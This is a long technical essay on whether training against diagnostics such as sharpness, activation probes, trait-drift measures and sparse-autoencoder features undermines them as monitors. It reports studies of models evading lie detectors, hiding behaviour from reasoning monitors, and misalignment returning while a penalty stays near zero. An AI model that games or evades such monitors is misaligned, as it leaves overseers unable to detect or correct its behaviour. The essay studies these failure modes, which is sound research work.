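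Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that networks usually don't diverge when their sharpness passes this boundary. When gradient descent uses all the training data at each step, λ_max tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. Growing oscillations along the sharpest direction move the parameters to regions with less curvature, and the oscillations then die down. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

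The learning rate thus determines a set-point for sharpness, although nobody chose it for that purpose. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the sharpness at which training settles, whether or not the network generalises better. As with any controlled variable, a steady sharpness reading then gives little information about the other forces acting on it. With small random batches, the level at which sharpness settles is less exact and often lower, but the learning rate still strongly influences it.

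### What sharpness correlates with

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on then-current models using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares models in pairs. A correlation of zero means that sharpness orders as many pairs correctly as incorrectly.

For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test set where errors ranged from 45% to 95%. Among models fine-tuned from the image model CLIP, flatter models did worse on unusual kinds of image. High learning rates probably explain the CLIP result, because they lead to flatter minima and also overwrite useful features from pre-training.

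A smaller experiment showed how the older correlations could have arisen. Among ResNets trained on the small image dataset CIFAR-10, sharpness correlated fairly closely with test error when all the models used the same data augmentation. Across groups with different augmentation, the correlation was 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. A correlation of 0.30 means that ranking models by sharpness put 65% of pairs in the correct order. Within each group, sharpness also varied with the learning rate. A study that mainly varied the learning rate, in a setting where higher rates happen to help, would therefore find that flat minima generalise better.

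Two years later, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) examined SAM itself in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained networks with and without various regularisers from the same ten starting points and in the same data order. One of their measures, the Fisher–Rao norm, is insensitive to the rescaling of layers. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 they found:

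| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 |

SAM raised accuracy by 7 points while sharpness more than tripled and two other measures rose. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small, doubled the norm without changing accuracy. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the norm from 0.479 to 0.427.

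Mason-Williams and colleagues think that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In support, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points, varying the gap between the rings. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but those trained on closer rings had sharper minima. This is good evidence that a network can be sharp without having memorised its data.

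For CIFAR-10, the baseline's apparent flatness may also partly reflect confidence in memorised answers. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on how the loss changes when all the parameters grow by the same factor, and this change is close to zero for a network that is nearly certain about every training example. The baseline had fitted its training data almost perfectly and was the most overconfident of the five on new images.

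SAM's objective also differs from all three measures. It limits the worst loss at a chosen radius, and that loss can fall while the curvature at the exact minimum increases, so the result doesn't prove that SAM fails at its own objective. But it undermines the usual explanation for why SAM works, that flatness in general improves accuracy.

### A useful regulariser and a valid measure

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether penalising a quantity during training gives a better network from whether, across many trained networks, those with a lower value generalise better. Its example is the sum of squared parameters. Penalising this sum, as weight decay does, often improves test performance. But rescaling the layers can change the sum greatly without changing the function, so we may learn little about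 a particular network from the sum.

They then tested pairs of measures, one for sharpness and one for complexity. For all pairs of networks in which one had the lower value on both measures, they counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss. For a ResNet18 without normalisation layers, the Hessian trace and the parameter norm were wrong in 49.5% of these cases, which is about chance. Replacing the trace with the average rise in loss under large random perturbations reduced this to 3.4%. The typical perturbation was half the size of each parameter, so this measure has little to do with curvature at the minimum. Even the better measures failed in some settings, including a WideResNet without normalisation, where they were wrong in about 30% of cases or more.

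SAM and weight decay can therefore work even though the diagnostics behind them explain little. A penalty changes the whole training run, so it may help through a side effect, such as discouraging overconfidence. To show that it helps, researchers only need to compare runs with and without it, using a measure that isn't part of the penalty. This comparison isn't evidence that the penalised number measures generalisation.

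A quantity that explains generalisation well can still be a poor regulariser. Cheng and colleagues expect such a quantity to be a promising regulariser in general, although not always the best one, which seems too optimistic. Their networks came from ordinary training with different settings, and a good correlation among such networks doesn't determine how gradient descent will change a network to optimise the quantity directly. Their most reliable complexity measure is the overall size of a network's outputs, after subtracting the average over classes. Paired with sharpness under large perturbations, it was wrong in only 1.5% to 3.4% of cases in four CIFAR-10 settings.

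When this measure is used as a penalty, however, training can easily lower it by shrinking the final layer. With ten classes, the predicted probabilities then move towards 10% each, and the loss approaches ln 10, or 2.30, on both training and test data. Complexity, sharpness and the generalisation gap all go towards zero, while the network still picks the same class for every image. The ordinary loss would counteract this, but a strong enough penalty would still shrink the layer to some extent.

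Entropy is also used as both a diagnostic and a control signal. A steep fall in entropy can be a useful warning that a model has stopped trying different solutions, even if a uniform entropy bonus is a poor remedy. Entropy can no longer provide that warning once a controller holds it at its initial value. Developers then have to count how many problems the model never solves, or compare its solutions, to find out whether it is still exploring.

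## Penalties on a model's internal readouts

Entropy and sharpness are general measures, and a polite response can have the same entropy as an abusive one. To measure a specific property such as toxicity or dishonesty, developers can train a probe on the model's activations. Some have then trained the model against the probe's reading. Gradients may or may not flow through the probe during this training, which changes what the optimiser can do with the reading.

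### From activations to a reading

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations h at one layer and converts it into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers fit the probe's weights w and offset b to examples they have labelled. If the weighted sum w·h + b is 2, the probe gives an 88% chance that the property is present. If the sum is −2, it gives a 12% chance.

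Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted such probes to Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters. They used a version without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version rarely wrote anything toxic. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions, and they averaged its activations over the tokens of each response. An existing text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 responses, and probes at layer 20 detected toxicity best.

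Probes fitted to different sets of 500 responses pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine of 0.25. They were still much more aligned than two random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Moving the activations along one probe's direction would therefore also change the other probes' readings, by about a quarter as much if their weights are equally large.

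### Penalty or judge

Wehner and Fritz used their probes in two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example texts with the usual next-token loss, they added the probe's output p to the loss as a penalty with weight λ. They froze the probe, so only the model could change. The penalty pushes the activations in the direction −w with a strength of λp(1 − p), and backpropagation computes the parameter changes that produce this shift. The optimiser can therefore lower the probe's reading directly, without first making the model's text less toxic, and a shift along one direction out of more than a thousand may have little effect on what the model writes. In this experiment, the probe's input was the average activation over a whole training batch, so the penalty pushed the activations of every token the same way, whether the token belonged to an insult or to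 a harmless phrase.

In preference training, the probe acted only as a judge. The original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe picked the least toxic as the preferred response y₊ and the most toxic as the rejected response y₋. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, then trained the model π on these pairs by minimising

−log σ(β [log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))])

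where π_ref is the original model and β was 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

The probe contributes very little information here. Choosing a best and a worst response out of five has 20 possible outcomes, so the probe provides at most 4.3 bits per prompt. The responses were all chosen before training began, so the probe's readings of the changed model had no effect on training. Training would therefore not have rewarded a shift in the activations that lowered the reading without changing the text.

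Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because the probe scores responses from the changing model but affects training only through the reward. The blog post *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes a result by Taufeeque and colleagues that penalizing the model through the reward creates no direct pressure to alter the activations, though it still creates the indirect pressure that any reward does. In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations and reports that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

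### The toxicity experiment

Wehner and Fritz then tested how well three kinds of probe could still detect toxicity in the trained models. Training probes had supplied the penalty or chosen the pairs. Held-out probes also came from the original model, but the team did not use them in training. Retrained probes were newly fitted to the trained model's activations. The team measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5.

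| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier as judge | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe as judge | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes as judge | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
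| Fine-tuning, ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22–23% of the test prompts. All three DPO runs reduced this share without noticeably damaging the model's general ability to predict text. Contrary to what one would expect from Goodhart's law, toxicity stayed easier to detect after training with probes as the judge than after training with the text classifier, which involved no probes.

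Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads, because it requires distinguishing the preferred response from the rejected one. This is plausible if pairs chosen by a probe differ mainly in those features. But DPO trains the model only on the pairs, not on the probe's readings, so it doesn't directly reward the model for remaining readable to the probe.

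The same text classifier chose the baseline's training pairs, measured its final toxicity and labelled the responses used to test the probes. If training led the model to produce toxic responses that the classifier misses, the toxicity figure of 11% would be too low. A probe that correctly flagged those responses would also lose AUROC, because the classifier would have labelled them harmless. Labelling errors could therefore account for part of the baseline's apparent loss of detection. Relabelling the responses by hand or with a second classifier could settle this.

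Ordinary preference training doesn't always disturb probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions at several training stages of Olmo, an openly documented family of language models. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training had pairwise cosines of at least 0.998. The property and the models were different, but the result makes the baseline's drop to 0.770 look unusual.

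Chance is another possible explanation. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one seed and describe the results as noisy. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the classifier's advantage over a single probe was three responses (11 toxic responses against 14). If the AUROC figures come from a similar number of responses, the standard error of the baseline's 0.866 is about 0.07, as large as the gap between it and the 0.938 for one probe.

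### What the penalty achieved

The fine-tuning runs used toxic comments, and the penalty was meant to let the model learn from them without becoming more toxic. The penalty barely helped, as toxicity rose to 38% without it and 35% with it. In a separate comparison of settings, the rates were 40% without a penalty and 37% with what appears to be the same ten-probe setup. Repeating the experiment therefore changed the rates by 2 points, almost as much as the 3-point difference between runs with and without the penalty.

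Making the penalty stronger hardly helped. In that comparison, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 changed toxicity from 37% to 34% with the best way of combining ten probes, and from 36% to 38% with averaging. One possible reason is that the gradient's strength is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probe's reading. This factor is 0.25 at a reading of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so once the reading is low, the penalty has little effect on training, even if the model is as toxic as before.

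The training probe's AUROC fell only from 0.974 to 0.942, but AUROC can stay high even when the readings change a lot. Suppose the weighted sums for two toxic responses are 2 and 1, and those for two harmless ones are −1 and −2. A threshold of zero separates them perfectly. If training lowers all four by 3, they become −1, −2, −4 and −5. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe now flags nothing. Wehner and Fritz believe something like this happened, since their fine-tuning seems to have lowered the scores while mostly preserving their order. A new threshold would restore much of the accuracy, but setting it requires labelled responses from the trained model.

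The paper concludes that probe ensembles are largely unnecessary when developers can retrain a probe afterwards. This fits the fine-tuning runs, where a retrained probe scored 0.957 or higher, but not the classifier baseline, where the retrained probes did worse than the held-out ones. The paper also can't establish whether DPO removed the toxic processing or left it in place while making the outputs harmless.

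Other results are less reassuring. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Cundy and Gleave in which preference training with lie detectors led models either to be honest or to evade the detectors, depending on the setup. Models trained directly against a monitor of their reasoning, like those in Baker and colleagues' coding experiment, can also continue the unwanted behaviour but stop revealing it in their reasoning. Developers may train against the reasoning by accident when a grader sees it.

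### A corridor for trait drift

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) penalised a different kind of readout. Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model gets a system prompt that makes it prefer owls and then writes sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers may come to prefer owls too. In the more worrying version, the teacher's prompt makes it malicious.

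Some evidence suggests that a single direction accounts for much of this effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that fine-tuning steadily shifts the student's activations along one direction, close to the one that the system prompt produces in the teacher. Liu and colleagues also track movement along a trait direction, but what they call a probe uses the probabilities that the student gives to a fixed set of answers rather than its activations.

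They build the measure before training:

1. Give the original model several system prompts, some with the trait and some neutral, and record the average log-probability per token of each answer in the bank.
2. For each question, subtract the average for neutral answers from the average for answers typical of the trait. Then subtract the mean result under the neutral prompts.
3. Keep the few main patterns in the resulting table, enough to cover 95% of its variation, and take the average difference between trait prompts and neutral ones as the trait direction.

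This gives a fixed list of weights w. During training, the drift coordinate is

δ(θ) = w·(ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ₀))

where ℓ(θ) lists the current log-probabilities of the answers and ℓ(θ₀) lists those before training. Suppose there are two questions with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If the student's preference for malicious answers rises by 2 on one and by 1 on the other, the drift is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

The penalty leaves the student alone inside a corridor and grows with the square of the distance outside it:

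L_total = L_task + λ [max(δ − τ_high, 0)² + max(τ_low − δ, 0)²]

Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.05 and based the width of the corridor on how much the questions differed in the original model. With a corridor from −0.1 to 0.1, a drift of 1.6 would add 0.11 to the loss, while a drift of 0.2 would add only 0.0005. Gradients flow through δ, so here too training can change the reading directly.

In the malicious version, ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced an average drift of 1.60, and 29.55% of the student's valid responses were misaligned. With the corridor, the drift ended at 0.00 and the misaligned share at 6.45%, and accuracy on the number task didn't change. A KL penalty strong enough to bring the misaligned share below 6.45% reduced accuracy by about 12 points.

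### Drift and behaviour

The penalty would flatten the drift curve whether the trait disappeared or survived in a form that these questions don't detect, so the flat curve is not evidence of success. The same is true of any controlled reading.

The 6.45% is better evidence because training never used the test behind it. Each student wrote 20 free-form responses to each of eight open questions, and another language model judged them. Drift had returned to its starting level, where the rate of misaligned responses was zero, but on this test more than a fifth of the transferred misbehaviour remained. The penalty had also made the students nearly identical on the drift measure even though they behaved differently. Across the three seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.02 for the final drift but 5.25 percentage points for the misaligned share.

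Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of direction mattered, using the owl version:

| Penalised direction | Drift on the main owl bank | Responses naming owls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.32 | 15.4% |
| Owl direction | 0.005 | 2.0% |
| Direction from shuffled animal labels | 1.91 | 2.6% |
| Random direction at right angles to the owl direction | 3.85 | 13.0% |

The original model named owls 1.1% of the time. The shuffled labels worked almost as well as the correct ones on behaviour, although they left far more drift (a reading of 1.91 instead of 0.005). The extra drift therefore made little difference to what the students wrote. Perhaps any penalty is enough if it keeps answers to questions about animals close to the original ones. The experiment supports the claim that the method works, but weakens the claim that it works by controlling this specific coordinate.

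Two more banks with different wording allowed a fairer measurement of drift. Students trained with a corridor on the main bank had a drift of 0.36 on the second bank and 1.12 on the third, compared with 8.1 and 6.7 without a penalty. Most of the reduction carried over, but it looked more complete on the penalised bank than it was. For dogs, even the direction of the change varied with the wording. The average preference for dogs fell from 28.9% to 13.6% with the corridor in the main experiment, but rose from 8.7% to 13.1% in another set of runs.

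Drift can also be a poor guide to behaviour when nobody penalises it. Llama students trained on malicious data from Qwen or Gemma drifted further than those trained on data from Llama itself, but all of them gave misaligned responses less than 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a single number may combine several parts of a complex trait.

Another method corrects each update directly. If δ is the current drift, q its gradient, and Δ the proposed parameter change, the drift after the step should be about δ + q·Δ. If that falls outside the corridor, the method makes the smallest change to Δ that brings the prediction back to the edge. All 30 students ended inside their corridors. Preference for the target animal fell in all four cases where ordinary training had clearly raised it, but the comparison with the penalty was mixed. In Qwen, 0.34% of responses named owls with the correction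 and 2.0% with the penalty, while for tigers the figures were 3.1% and 1.1%.

Behaviour tests also have limits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed an owl preference through successive generations of students. With no special context, tenth-generation students no longer expressed it. But owl responses appeared when the experimenters added the difference between such a student and the original model to the original model's activations. This may have amplified a trace too weak to affect the student by itself. A positive reading along a trait direction is also inconclusive, because a decoy direction, built the same way but without the owl contrast, gave readings of similar size.

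### Misalignment that came back

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) show what can happen when training under a penalty continues for longer. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give incorrect financial advice and tried to keep the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects.

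Their penalty uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. To choose features, they compared the original model with a misaligned one and looked for large changes. They kept features that could cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when removed from the misaligned one. The final set had 20 features at layer 20. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

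max(z − z_base, 0)²

where z is the feature's current activation and z_base its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. An increase from 0.5 to 0.7 costs 0.04, while a decrease costs nothing. For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

This worked well for one pass through the data. Misaligned responses on separate test questions fell from 40% to 21% at a moderate penalty weight, and to 2.8% at a very high weight, where 12% of responses became incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also helped when the training data gave bad advice on other subjects. On average across six domains, the best-documented setting removed 93% of the misalignment and reduced performance on the intended task by about 4%. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered here.

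With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes with a penalty weight of 3,000, about 32% of responses were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout the run, so a developer who watched only the penalty would have concluded that the method was still working.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, later layers might have learned to restore the behaviour, or other features at or before layer 20 might have taken over. The evidence favours the last of these:

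- Misalignment still returned when they froze every layer after layer 20, so changes in the later layers weren't necessary.
- Replacing the layer-20 activations of each generated token with those of the original model removed the misalignment completely, which places the cause at that layer or earlier.
- A new search found other layer-20 features that could influence misalignment, though less strongly than the original 20. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment consistently lower in longer runs.

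This looks like another internal route, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The main evidence against a change in the features' meaning is that the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations well, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature kept its old role. The penalty also applies only to the training text, which was financial advice, while the misalignment appeared on other questions. A penalty near zero therefore doesn't show that the 20 features stayed low on those questions.

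This problem did not appear within the ten passes of the corridor experiments, but Liu and colleagues name escape during longer training as an open risk. Their penalty also acts on one fixed coordinate, so training can still move the model in many other directions.

### Steering instead of penalising

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues described an alternative called preventative steering. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The method adds a trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

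Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of the trait it learns. Suppose that fitting some bad training data requires a shift of 5 units along the trait direction. If steering supplies 4 of them, the parameters only have to learn the remaining 1, and only that 1 remains when the steering vector is removed. A penalty leaves the required shift at 5 but raises the loss for making it along this direction, which creates pressure to fit the data some other way. Steering should weaken that pressure, and it doesn't reward the model for a low reading.

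Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty with preventative steering over the same six domains. The penalty removed more misalignment for a similar loss of performance on the intended task, and it did better than a KL penalty or steering only after training. But they developed the penalty themselves, and the comparison covers the short runs in which the penalty works best. Longer runs with both methods would show whether steering avoids the later return of misalignment.

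Steering during training seems to preserve more of what a model learns than steering afterwards. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi taught a Qwen model 1,000 new facts. This raised its accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Steering during training brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering afterwards reduced hallucination by the same amount, but accuracy fell to 37%.

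Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found a much weaker effect on the trait. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, which raised expression of the trait to 89–100%. At the strongest steering, hallucination was still 70–95% and sycophancy 28–76%. One possible reason is that they steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

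The steering had a larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which it didn't target. Steering against hallucination reduced compliance on the HarmBench safety test from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 61% to 22% in Llama. Most of this change came at strengths where hallucination was still above 96%. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these runs, so the usual checks would not have detected the shift in safety.

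Each of these results comes from a single run. The drop in harmful compliance may also be mostly a return to normal, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals. Without steering, the Llama model complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucination data and with 8% after training on sycophancy data.

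## Selecting runs by a diagnostic instead of training on it

Developers can also keep a diagnostic out of training and use it only to decide which finished model to keep. Selection differs in kind from a training penalty, even though both favor a model with a good reading, because choosing among independent runs can't produce a model that ordinary training wouldn't have produced. The difference shrinks when developers use the scores of earlier runs to design later ones.

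### Resampling and penalising

The researcher Matt MacDermott made the case for selection in 2025, and a 2026 blog post, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, discusses his argument. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) He imagines developers with a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one with the aims they intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails has parameters very close to those of one that passes.

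Suppose the developers pick ideas at random and discard any model that fails. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of these pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developers need 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

Now suppose they add to the loss a penalty for failing the test. A misaligned model needs only a small change in its parameters to avoid the penalty, so gradient descent will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Nearly all models then pass, but still about 10% are aligned. The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% figure is a guess about gradient descent, as MacDermott acknowledges.

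He compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you ask passers-by to translate a sentence, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. But if you advertise the prize on a poster that includes the sentence, people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

The guess about penalties can be too pessimistic. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors, in which models trained by reinforcement learning against a weak detector lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time when trained with a detector that caught over 80% of lies, with a strong KL penalty, or with DPO. Penalties can therefore work if honesty is easier to learn than evasion, a case that MacDermott's assumption rules out.

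Selection also achieves little with a poor test. In MacDermott's weaker case, only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several tests helps if their errors are independent. Two tests like the original one would raise the chance of alignment from 10% to 90%, although developers would need about 11 runs for each model that passed both.

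### The best of 100 runs

The earlier example m = u + 3v allows the same comparison for a numerical reading. Across ordinary runs, the underlying quantity u has a standard deviation of 1 and the unwanted habit v one of 0.1. The best of 100 runs by m is on average about 2.5 standard deviations of m above the mean, which is a reading of 2.62. Gradient ascent can reach the same reading from an average run, but the two models are very different:

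| Method | Reading m | Gain in u | Gain in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 runs | 2.62 | 2.40 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.62 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

Gradient ascent moves v by nearly eight of its standard deviations, and selection by less than one.

The selection figures assume that the runs are independent, that u and v are independent and normally distributed, and that nothing else affects m. If extreme values of v were more common, the selected run could easily be one with a very large v. The gradient ascent figures assume plain gradient steps and one parameter each for u and v, with equal effects. With Adam's equal-sized first steps, u would rise by 0.65 instead of 0.26.

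Selection is also safer because it's hard to raise the reading far this way. The best of 10,000 runs has a reading of only about 4.0 on average. A reading of 10 would take around 2 × 10²¹ runs, though gradient ascent reaches it easily. To match selection's gain of 2.4 in u, gradient ascent would have to raise the reading to 24. By then v would be 72 standard deviations from its mean, and there would be little reason to trust that m still equalled u + 3v.

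### Correlated ideas and hidden proxies

One reply to MacDermott is that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. The same community comes up with them, and if alignment is hard, most of them may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. A model that passes after one failure has a 10% chance, and one that passes after two failures has a 1.2% chance, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. Developers who resample until something passes will always get a passing model, and it will be aligned in 10% of cases, the same as without the test.

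Reality is presumably somewhere between this and full independence. Developers can partly protect themselves by setting a limit on attempts in advance and by treating repeated failures as evidence against the whole list.

Another reply is that training on a diagnostic might make more models aligned in the first place. Bayes' rule gives the odds for a model that passes:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

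In MacDermott's example this is 9 × 1/9, or even odds. If a penalty makes every model pass, the ratio in brackets falls to 1 and the test becomes useless. But if the penalty also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers do better than with resampling, and with one run instead of 5.6. This could happen if a model can't yet fool the test early in training and keeps the values it learns during that period. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether the gain in the base rate outweighs the loss in the test.

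The ordinary training objective may also already contain proxies for the test. Text from the internet may describe it, and a reward model may favour the answers that pass it. A test that nobody deliberately trained on can therefore be less informative than it seems. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the key factor is the correlation between the failures of the training measures and those of the evaluation measures. Suppose 10% of models are aligned, and training makes every model pass one test without changing that share. Developers hold back a second test that is right 90% of the time. If the second test's errors are unrelated to whatever let models pass the first, a model that passes the second has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the same trick gets models past both tests, the chance stays at 10%.

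MacDermott also acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and usually want the highest score they can get, rather than drawing ideas at random until one passes. He still considers this much closer to random sampling than to gradient descent, since overfitting to validation data is a comparatively small problem in practice.

### How a validation set wears out

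Testing many models on the same data does little harm if developers choose all the models beforehand. For k such models and n examples, every measured error rate is within

√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

of the true rate, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for a thousand. The formula stops applying when the results of early tests influence later models, because those models then depend on which examples happen to be in the set. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis.

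*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data kept back for checking), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on such data. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each, then let 500 of them vote on the label. The measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

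Chance alone explains this figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes will pass the filter by luck, with an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Each one barely helps predict the labels, but together they shift the total vote by about 7.6 towards the right answer, against a standard deviation of 22.4, which is enough for an accuracy of 63%. The analyst used the holdout set only to check one attribute at a time and never trained on it in the usual sense.

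### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout data. The analyst can ask for the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier is right. The algorithm has a threshold T and a budget B, and works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to T.
2. For each question, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
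3. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold, with some fresh noise added, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for T.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a classifier scores 72% on the training set and 70% on the holdout set, the analyst gets 72% and learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 80% and 70%, the analyst might get 70.6%, and the budget shrinks. The noise ensures that replacing any single holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. The analyst's next question therefore can't depend much on the peculiarities of the holdout set.

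The guarantee covers a whole series of q questions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With a probability of at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the analyst has overfitted B times. Overfitting here means asking a question whose training average is more than τ/2 from the truth. The holdout set needs a size of the order of

(ln(q/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(q/β)/τ))}

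The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit.

This formula leaves out enormous constants. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 and answers within 5 points at 95% confidence, the proof requires roughly 70 million holdout examples. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used much less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still worked with 10,000 examples. It stopped the analyst from overfitting to random labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal.

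Thresholdout only protects against errors that come from having a limited number of examples, so it can't correct a diagnostic that measures the wrong thing. In the example m = u + 3v, a larger v raises the reading on fresh data too, so the increase would pass Thresholdout's check.

### Answers of one bit

A simpler protection is to limit how much information the search gets from the validation set. If everything a developer has learned from that set fits into k bits, the developer could have built at most 2ᵏ different models in response. A bound that holds for all of these models at once also holds for the one the developer built.

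*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applied this idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research. After submitting each model, an agent learned only whether the model beat the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 submissions, the first model to become the best has a margin of error of 2.4 points. The seventh has a margin of 4.7 points, because about 14 million different sequences of answers could have led to it. The agents did at least as well with this feedback as with full scores.

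They also tested a possible reason why well-known benchmarks have remained informative after years of reuse, which is that successful strategies may be too simple to contain much information about the validation data. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores, another summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals on eight datasets. In one case, a 16-token summary was enough to train a small language model equally well, but an 8-token summary was not.

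The formal guarantee for such summaries is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the guarantee for a 32-token summary has a margin of about 20 points. Better evidence comes from agents that could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on separate data. This extra gain disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the models from short summaries. The rebuilding test identified all 38 inflated checkpoints, and 91% of the checkpoints without inflated results passed.

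Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a stricter procedure for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. They distinguish three ways in which a worthless change can look like an improvement. The best of several candidates may have been lucky, some test will eventually err if there are enough of them, and later candidates may have adapted to the evaluation set. Their method, REUSE, tells the system only which candidate it accepts, if any. It then divides a total error probability α among all the comparisons that could have arisen:

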